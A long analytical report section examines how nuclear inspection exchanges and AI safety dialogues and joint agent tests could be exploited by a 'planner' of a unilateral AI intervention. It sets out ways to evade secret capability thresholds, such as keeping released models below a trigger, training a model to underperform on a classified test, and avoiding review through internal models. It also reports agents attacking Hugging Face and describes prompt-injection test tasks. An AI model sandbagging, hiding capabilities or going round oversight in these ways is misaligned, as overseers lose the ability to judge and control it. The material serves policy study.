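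Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation on 25 June, the day after the ceasefire. President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect a week later, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran officially suspends cooperation with IAEA* (2025). According to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, the law banned new surveillance cameras, inspector visits and reports to the IAEA, and let Iran's Supreme National Security Council decide whether to resume cooperation. The conditions for resuming included security for nuclear sites and respect for what Iran considers its right to enrich uranium.

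The IAEA called the suspension "deeply regrettable". Grossi had said before and during the war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, because an attack could cause a radiological accident. The Stimson Center wrote that Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July, but L'Orient Today, in *IAEA says Iran suspending cooperation with agency is deeply regrettable*, reported that the agency said it had withdrawn them for their safety.

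Cooperation resumed for a while. The two sides agreed on practical steps in Cairo later in 2025, and Iran's ambassador to the agency said the country had given inspectors access to all its undamaged facilities. On 20 November the board demanded full cooperation without delay, and Araghchi declared the Cairo understanding over, as Al-Ahed News (2025) reported. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

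The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. The only site inspectors had visited since February was the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This doesn't mean Iran has diverted any of it. Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its foreign ministry said it expected no change in cooperation for the time being, according to Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026).

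*Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, published by Israel National News, covers two opposing statements. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that no country can suspend its inspection agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats end, with credible guarantees against new ones. Iran's written complaints also went beyond spying. In a September note published by the Mehr News Agency, its mission in Vienna objected that the IAEA had ignored warnings of an attack, that Grossi had not condemned the strikes, and that his public remarks gave hostile governments material to use.

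On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The war prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the facility is, according to Libnanews (2026). Before the strikes, disclosing the location would have been an ordinary part of the inspection process, but now it would also reveal a target.

### The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

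American and Chinese nuclear scientists began visiting one another in the 1970s, and some of what they learned was militarily useful. A 2026 history from the American Foreign Service Association describes how Yang Fujia, a Chinese nuclear physicist, arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. Information they gathered about the rock and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

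Some of this information came from Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Agnew agreed to return to China only if he could see its nuclear test site, and went as a private citizen. There he told his hosts that he was interested in geology, picked up samples of drilled rock with their permission, and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Agnew had been open about his interests. At a banquet in Washington in 1979, he had told a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang that his own field was "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

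A formal programme between the laboratories followed in the mid-1990s, after the US State Department asked for one. It brought together the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, described the programme from the inside, as the manager of Sandia's part in it. The scientists mostly worked on three things:

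- Protecting nuclear material. The main project was a demonstration near Beijing, planned for July 1998, of how to guard and account for material in a vault. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.
- Verifying the ban on nuclear tests. The two sides compared computer models for tracing airborne material back to its source.
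- Controlling exports. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons scientists help decide which technologies the government should restrict.

No money went to China, and officials on both sides supervised the work closely. On the American side, a group from six departments and agencies set policy and reviewed the results.

The Chinese also protected themselves. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of ground tremors from mining, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because, whatever the Americans intended, the data might help someone work out how powerful past tests had been.

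In Washington, however, attention turned to what China might be learning. In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, initially to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee widened its investigation to the laboratories and unanimously approved its report that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The public version, released in May 1999, alleged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

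The committee treated the exchanges as part of this effort. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes passages in which the committee said that senior managers from the Chinese academy had visited American laboratories at least twice to "acquire information and collect intelligence". The committee accepted that the official discussions were supposed to cover only arms control and the accounting of nuclear material. It was mainly concerned that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside those discussions and single some out as sources. It also said that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims, and it noted the laboratories' claim that both sides benefited.

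China denied stealing any secrets. In December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, a group working with Stanford University, published *The Cox Committee Report*, a detailed rebuttal of the committee's public report. They found that the public report offered no evidence for its broadest claims about stolen weapon designs, apart from the case of an agent who had come forward with data on one system. The public report also didn't separate what China might have stolen from what it had worked out for itself or read in published sources. An earlier official review had also failed to determine how much China had learned from espionage rather than from contacts between scientists, publications or its own research. Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that classified evidence might support some of the committee's conclusions.

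Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who wrote the part of the rebuttal on the exchanges, said that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the start and set up controls to manage it, which the committee did not discuss. Di Capua was responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, and the rebuttal's editor had previously worked there for 36 years, so they were defending colleagues as well as a policy. But their criticism was fair, because the committee had shown that the visits created opportunities for spying and had said much less about whether the controls worked.

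The United States suspended the programme anyway. According to Pacific Forum, the two countries have not cooperated directly on securing military nuclear material since. Fifteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that they should resume cooperation with less sensitive activities, Nextgov reported in *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). In July 2026 experts from both countries met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, but official work on the subject had stalled, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting.

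China would also have found grounds for suspicion if it had reread the exchanges. Prindle mentioned that the US embassy in Beijing valued the export control workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. The embassy probably meant that there was nobody else to talk to about controls, but an official looking for signs of espionage would see one in that phrase.

### An exchange with limits set in advance

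The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 seemed riskier than any of these workshops, since American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check the limit had held up its ratification. The Soviet Union preferred to measure tremors from many miles away, while the United States preferred CORRTEX, a method it considered more accurate. CORRTEX uses an electrical cable buried within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the size of the blast.

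Putting foreign equipment that close to a bomb was an obvious opportunity for spying. Soviet officials would consider it only if the measurements did not also reveal how the bomb was built or what it contained, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The two governments therefore spent months agreeing on the details:

- The explosions would be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and each side could use its preferred method.
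- Each side would provide data on five of its past tests. The Soviet Union had never before supplied such detail.
- No more than 45 visitors could be at a test site at one time, and neither side could attach instruments to the other's device. *In 1988, Soviet and American inspectors swapped places* (2014) describes these two rules.

The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on other secrets. It had a reason to say this, because it wanted the Soviet Union to adopt the method. But the results helped settle the dispute, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

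The 45 visitors could notice things even if they followed every rule, but the limits gave both sides a written record of what the visitors were there to learn, and an unapproved instrument would have been a clear breach. Iraq had also consented to the relay stations, but it knew what they were for without knowing everything they could do. Precise limits are also easier to agree on when each side mainly needs one number, in this case the size of an explosion.

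### What people reread, and whether misuse was necessary

The complaints in these cases were mostly about access, whereas the published advice on AI exchanges concentrates on technical knowledge that could help a rival build something. Iraq objected to people and equipment on its territory, Iran to what inspectors might have said about its scientists and sites, and the Cox committee to conversations outside the official meetings. The committee also accused China of stealing weapon designs, but it didn't claim that anyone had handed them over at a workshop. The technical content of the US-Chinese exchange, alarm displays and accounting software, attracted much less suspicion.

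Equipment left in place is especially easy to reinterpret as spying, because it can serve a second purpose after people stop paying attention to it, and maintaining it requires return visits. This matters for proposals to inspect data centres. Names and locations often seem unimportant when someone supplies them, and their usefulness becomes obvious only after an attack.

Cooperation could stop without real misuse. The evidence of misuse is strong in Iraq, but in Iran nobody has publicly proved the spying charge, and the American laboratories lost their programme without public proof that China had used it to obtain secrets. Suspicion was not the only factor, though. Iraq had shut out the inspectors before the newspaper stories appeared, Iran had just been through a war, and the Cox committee was investigating much more than the laboratories. In each case, some people already had other reasons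 to end or restrict the exchange, and the charge of spying gave them a good argument for doing so. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often exchanges between rivals end in such accusations.

The misuse in Iraq damaged UNSCOM most, although it had not known about the hidden antennas. An honest intermediary that vouches for its staff and equipment can lose its reputation because of what a member government does without its knowledge. AI safety institutes that pass on information from developers or foreign partners would face a similar risk.

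In Iraq, reporters had good evidence that Americans had collected the information, but people disagreed about how the Americans had used it. If an AI plan were exposed, the target would instead know the purpose but might not know which of its many conversations had contributed to the plan.

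## Red lines and capability thresholds at the International Dialogues on AI Safety

If a plan for a unilateral AI intervention were discovered, investigators in Beijing and Washington would probably look early at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together five times since 2023. The scientists sign a public statement at each meeting, and much of what they have agreed concerns red lines and capability thresholds.

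### How the meetings work

The Safe AI Forum organises the series. It began as a project within FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS states on its website that the forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs, which makes it harder to argue that a developer set up the meetings to study its rivals. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the partners at the Shanghai meeting, builds its own models.

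Each meeting since the first dialogue has lasted two to four days. The scientists usually talk among themselves, agree on a statement and then take it to people with more power. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they spent the first day in Beijing on research agendas and possible regulation, and on the second day they met executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. In Venice, former heads of state joined for the later part of the programme.

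Participants also have plenty of time to talk outside the sessions. The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and China's main AI conference opened in the same city the next day. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes that conference as a hub for workshops, policy dialogues and side events.

The IDAIS website doesn't give a confidentiality rule, not even the Chatham House Rule, which Guest and colleagues recommend to organisers. The participants may have a private one. The website also has no minutes, drafts or names of the officials who came to the side meetings.

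IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists ByteDance's head of research among the Beijing signatories. The Shanghai signatories include a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, an adviser to the American developer xAI, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. People in such jobs may know about unreleased models or policies in preparation. There is no sign that any of them disclosed anything improper.

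### What the scientists agreed

At Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to monitor large data centres and make developers register every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted developers to tell the authorities how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests. Their statement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its boldest proposal was to require operators to immediately terminate any AI system that crossed a red line, along with all copies. Governments would work together to preserve the ability to do this.

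A working procedure for shutting down every copy of someone else's model is close to what a planner needs. The Oxford statement contains no such procedure, but a participant who later helped a government design one would have knowledge that a planner would want.

The Oxford group left the red lines themselves for later. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

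- **Replication or improvement:** an AI system should need people's explicit approval and help before it can copy or improve itself.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
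- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Whether a system has crossed a red line can depend on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which the scientists did not define. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could reasonably disagree about whether this did enough harm to cross the line on cyberattacks. The scientists did ask for methods to make the lines testable before any system was likely to cross them. They also proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules.

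In Venice that September, participants proposed adding early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below the threshold. Once a model passed it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system has a low probability of causing harm, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. Auditors would need access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces these recommendations and two others.

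One recommendation was to prepare for emergencies. A new international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including model registration and tripwires, which are conditions that trigger action. Experts and authorities would also draw up contingency plans. The other recommendation was to fund research on verification, so that states could check a developer's test results and, eventually, one another's declarations of large training runs.

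The contingency plans would interest a planner more than anything else in the Venice statement, because they have to specify who responds and how. The scientists called for such plans but did not publish any.

The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. In the statement, the scientists wrote that some current systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. According to IDAIS's summary, they called for mandatory evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, for systems designed to be safe from the start, and for verifiable global red lines. Verifying compliance would require a test, and each country's results would show roughly how close its models were to the line.

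At the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the scientists turned their attention to the misuse of AI. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They recommended that governments and developers jointly set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A legal compact would make these thresholds binding. For biology, they suggested graded oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels.

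Tsinghua University (2026) published the London statement in English with an official Chinese translation. The scientists recommended that states treat the spread of these capabilities to non-state actors as a common threat, and gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordinating. In the English text, non-state actors include non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while in the Chinese text they are actors without government authorisation. A government planning an intervention would therefore fall outside that threat, but a company planning one might not, although the signatories were probably not thinking of AI developers.

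### What only the participants know

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain no numerical trigger for action and no test result from an unreleased model. A planner who learned either from a dialogue must have learned it in conversation. Nobody outside the meetings knows what participants told each other, so the rest of this section covers what they could have shared.

Unreleased models are the most obvious concern. A session on deception is likely to include examples, and a developer's employee might have a better one from inside the company than from the published literature. Even a remark that a certain problem had gone away would suggest progress. But this information doesn't stay useful for long. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a planner would have learned little about anyone's position in late 2026 from a remark made in Shanghai in July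 2025.

Candid views about one's own government stay useful for longer. A Chinese professor might say that a certain ministry doesn't take loss of control seriously, or an American might say that the White House would never act on AI without the intelligence agencies. Either remark could help a planner guess how quickly a government would respond. It could also get the speaker into trouble at home, so after an exposure, the people who knew most about what the planner had heard might be the least willing to talk.

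Some information about who has influence is already public. Ya-Qin Zhang, a co-founder of the dialogues, said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traced China's counterpart to the safety institutes to years of positioning by well-connected experts, while senior Chinese figures were also taking part in international forums. A planner could read this, but watching the same experts with officials at a side meeting would reveal things that are hard to learn from reading, such as whose opinion the officials asked for first.

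The public statements also offer hints about what a delegation would not accept. The Oxford demand for immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies is missing from the Beijing statement, which defined the red lines five months later. Someone may have objected, or the group may have run out of time. The participants know which, and a planner among them might have learned how a government would react to a demand to switch off its models. This would still be weak evidence about the government, because scientists at a Track II meeting don't negotiate for governments.

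Someone looking for hidden disagreements could also find false ones. The end of the London statement says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese translation. This is almost certainly a translation error, but after an exposure people could easily treat it as evidence of what the Chinese side had refused to sign.

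Contact also continues between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, the head of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to Tsinghua University, which discussed AI safety with Andrew Yao and others. The visit was ordinary academic business, and the university publicised it in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which gives only the subject of the discussions.

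### What a threshold reveals

A published red line shows what its authors fear. Anyone can learn from the Beijing statement that leading scientists in both China and the West worry about AI systems that copy themselves. This gives the planner no advantage, because everyone else can read the statement too.

An unpublished numerical trigger is much more useful to a planner. Suppose a government runs foreign models through 100 secret cyber tasks and puts its data centres on alert when any model completes 70. A planner who knew the number and had the tasks could keep its released models below 70 while training a stronger one in private. The planner could also predict when the alert would come. If its released models scored 60 and were improving by five points a month, it would have about two months.

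Without the tasks, the number 70 would be much less useful, because the planner couldn't tell how close its own models were to it. Officials might also be willing to act before a model reached the trigger if they had other reasons to worry, and then the information would mislead the planner.

Developers publish some of their own thresholds, which makes their later actions more informative. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be the first to reach the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new, stricter security standards. Rivals and the public therefore learned roughly how capable the model was and that some of its existing uses did not meet those standards. The public could also judge whether OpenAI was following its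 own rules. Because the announcement was public, a question about it at a dialogue would be almost no evidence of a hidden purpose.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois also set public thresholds, using the amount of computing power to define which models they cover, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A rival can look up these thresholds to learn which developers have legal duties, but would learn little about when officials would become alarmed.

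### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has kept its own threshold secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing AI models' cyber capabilities. The order also required them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to such models.

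In early August, officials went over the finished framework with a group of large companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Journalists have since reported parts of it, for example in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

| What a rival might want to know | What has come out | How |
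|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Advanced cyber capabilities | Executive order |
| Who decides that a model is covered | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Executive order |
| How long the government has the model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Executive order |
| Which models are covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; officials later considered adding models that anyone can download | Press reports |
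| When companies should submit a model | When it is as close to launch as possible | Press reports |
| What score makes a model "covered" | Nothing | |
| Which trusted partners get early access | Nothing | |

Several organisations have tried to get the document released. One, the non-profit Protect Democracy, sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

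Even the list of withheld records contained some information. Twenty-eight were messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were already approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

Critics have mostly objected to secret rules on democratic grounds, but one of their arguments is also relevant to reconnaissance. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, accepted that there may be good reason to classify the test but saw none for hiding how the programme works. A rival would need the test and the score to stay just below the threshold. A developer that had the test could also train a model to do badly on it. Most of the procedure would be far less useful to them, and its more important parts are already public.

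The exception is a model that its developer doesn't intend to release, which the government may never review if companies submit models only when they are nearly ready for release. A unilateral intervention wouldn't require a release, so a planner inside an American developer could use an internal model to prepare the intervention without review. Officials may have other ways of finding out. But keeping the framework secret does little to prevent this, because the companies already know the rules. Secrecy mainly keeps the rules from allied governments and from outside experts who might have suggested how to close the gap. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

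CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that companies don't have to reveal whether they took part in a review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still said that the company had submitted Astra.

The decision to classify the test could also change how people see earlier conversations. Early-warning thresholds were a session topic in Venice in 2024, so a participant there could naturally have asked an American colleague what test result would make Washington step in. In late 2026, the same question to someone who has seen the classified test would be a request for a state secret. Investigators ought to judge the question by the rules at the time, but people who read old notes after an exposure may not check the date.

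Interest in the framework as a whole is weak evidence of reconnaissance. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. If someone privately asked an official with access to the score to share it, that would be harder to explain.

### Whether public results are enough

One defence of the dialogues is that a group which publishes its results has nothing to hide. This defence has considerable merit. The scientists want governments to adopt their proposals, so they have good reason to publicise them, and most of the scientists have no access to state or company secrets. Publication also protects participants by showing what the meeting was about. A participant who asked about thresholds in Venice can point to the published list of session topics, which would not explain a question about the guards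 at a data centre.

However, the statements don't record relationships or private remarks. A scientist who has met an official over dinner may be able to phone that official a year later. People also change jobs. Transformer reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement as president of the Carnegie Endowment, joined Anthropic in August 2026 as its first chief global affairs officer. There is nothing suspicious about such a move. But if a plan ever came to light at any developer, people who had spoken freely to a professor or the head of a think tank might find that this person had since joined that developer.

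This reply is weak because it applies to every conference where participants can talk privately. Neither honest scientists nor spies would leave a record of a private chat, so the missing record doesn't make either more likely. A short note of who attended each side meeting and what they discussed would help honest participants defend themselves. But it would also discourage some of the frank talk that makes the meetings worth holding, particularly among Chinese participants, who may take a greater risk by criticising their government.

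## Evaluation methods in the safety institutes' joint tests

The safety institutes have published far more about their joint tests than the scientists have about their dialogues. The published details include scores, settings and even a misnamed file that made some attempts fail. A reader can therefore examine each item the institutes shared and consider how a planner could have used it.

The institutes' international network has run three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to find out what particular models can do.

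### The first two exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in the weeks before the network's inaugural meeting in San Francisco. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One benchmark contained school mathematics problems, and another tested reading comprehension. The American institute also ran a benchmark in 14 languages.

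The three teams met weekly. When their mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, they exchanged code and output logs to find out why. They found two small causes, the limits on answer length and the way the software picked the final answer out of the text. Correcting these raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two teams' scores. The reading scores differed because the American team had spent extra time on its prompt and had the model reason step by step, while the British team gave only basic instructions. The American team scored 82.7, almost ten points higher than the British team.

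The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise in detail. The network first released the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The exercise tested AI agents, systems that plan a task, use software tools and act over many steps. Nine of the network's ten members took part. The United States did not, but the cybersecurity tests used code that its institute, CAISI, had written.

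Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Other tasks were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. Some harmless requests were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks. The others came from public datasets and were often changed so that the agent had to act rather than just answer a question.

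The institutes identify the models only by letter. Two models worked as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then judged the same runs, and the pass rates below come from them. (A closed model is one that only its developer can run or license, while anyone can download an open one.)

| Model | Role | Average result | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
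| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed about 46% of tasks | 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open) | Agent | Passed about 23% of tasks | 14–35% |
| C (large, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with people on about 23% | 15–36% |
| D (smaller, open) | Judge | Disagreed with people on about 28% | 23–41% |

The judges' averages come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results.

An agent could fail a test by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Pass rates were much lower than in the second exercise, where the models only had to hold a conversation and the best results were around 99%. This comparison is rough because the models and topics also differed.

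Results varied by language without a consistent pattern. When researchers told the agents to pose as a phone company and send a customer a link for resetting a payment PIN, both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. In Farsi, agents often began harmful tasks but failed to finish them. The Canadian team attributed this to weaker Farsi skills and expected the agents to become less safe as those skills improved.

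The judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless.

### Hacking tests

Britain led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers ran two open models, E and F, as agents on two public sets of hacking puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier.

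In the standard setup, an agent had ten attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. It could run commands and write Python programs. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| What changed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| The set of tasks | By far the largest: the models solved 57–68% on Intercode and 8–11% on Cybench |
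| Temperature | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F barely changed |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompts with extra reasoning instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing the Python or command-line tool | A slight decline |
| Number of attempts | The results became more certain up to about five attempts, then levelled off |

More tokens didn't help because Model E often used them to repeat a plan that had already failed. It used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Model F tended to end its attempts early. The agents coped fairly well with losing a tool. Without direct access to Python, they started it from the command line. Some failures came from errors in the tasks. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts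 to fail.

In their analysis, Seah and colleagues show Model E getting worse as the temperature rose, but in their list of key findings they attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The Japanese contributors also warn in an appendix that their letters may not match those in the main text. These are probably ordinary slips in a document with about 70 contributors. But an outside reader who doesn't know which models the letters stand for can't rerun the tests to check, and would have trouble using the results against anyone.

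### Singapore and South Korea's test of data leaks

The network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. It had just completed its first best-practice guide when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, have continued to test together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a test from June 2026 in which they gave agents 12 everyday tasks, six designed by each institute, with no attacker involved. In one of Singapore's tasks, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send out a summary of the last one, but the notes mention that the agent's employer may sue that company. In one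 of South Korea's, the agent has to copy software settings from a private project to a public one and leave out the passwords and keys. Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times on each of three agents, again identified only by letter.

No agent reliably did everything correctly and safely. The share of runs in which one did ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. An agent could do the job well and still leak information. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asked for details about the company's suppliers. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the agents met every requirement for correct work but broke at least one safety rule.

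The institutes agreed on the tasks and the scoring but built their test systems separately, and this affected the scores. On the Singaporean tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's system and 35% on South Korea's. The automated judging was much better than in 2025. People who checked samples agreed with the judge model on 99% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 96% in South Korea's. Agreement was probably this high because the judge model had to answer narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a software key.

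A planner would have learned little about real companies from this work. The institutes used their industry contacts to make the tasks realistic, but they invented the customers and documents.

### Why elicitation settings are sensitive

Elicitation is often the most sensitive part of an evaluation method. Its settings include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, and how much the model may reason before it answers.

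Good settings can make a model better at the task, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluations were a harder area for rivals to cooperate on. The American prompt from 2024 would have helped anyone who wanted Llama to answer reading questions, and an equally good prompt for a hacking test could help a hacker. Instructions don't always help, though. In the third exercise, extra reasoning instructions made no significant difference.

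In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and software with the network by default, but withhold the results of tests on unreleased models for now. Detailed evaluation methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous abilities, fall into a "gray area" between the two, because a leak could help people misuse AI.

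A planner would probably be more interested in what the settings reveal about the tester. Suppose an institute had raised the alarm when a model reached 80 on the 2024 reading comprehension test. The same model would have set off the alarm with the American prompt but not with the British one. Reading comprehension isn't a dangerous ability, but the same thing could happen with a test of cyberattacks. A planner inside an AI company who knew an institute's usual prompts could estimate whether the company's own model would pass as harmless.

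The number of attempts matters in a similar way. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, a tester who tries once will miss it 90% of the time, and one who tries ten times will still miss it about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten) if the attempts are independent. Uneven results are common in practice. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

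The settings from a single test don't stay useful to a planner for long. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model, so an institute that follows this advice will often change them. A planner would learn more from the institute's habits, such as how much time and money it will spend before it concludes that a model can't do something, because those probably change more slowly.

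Good scientific practice makes it harder to keep evaluation methods secret. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide that the network (NAAIMES) completed for Seoul, advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record which settings they tried and rejected. Other researchers need these records to judge whether a test was fair, but the records also show what the tester never tried. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing do too little to protect private information, particularly the evaluators' own.

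ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post by Canada's safety institute, favours openness by default. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for getting round safeguards, and a large part of their test questions, because developers could train models on published questions. But it suggests that evaluators could send the techniques securely to trustworthy parties, including members of the network. This would be sensible, except that a planner who worked for one of the members could then obtain the techniques.

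### Rating four items from the third exercise

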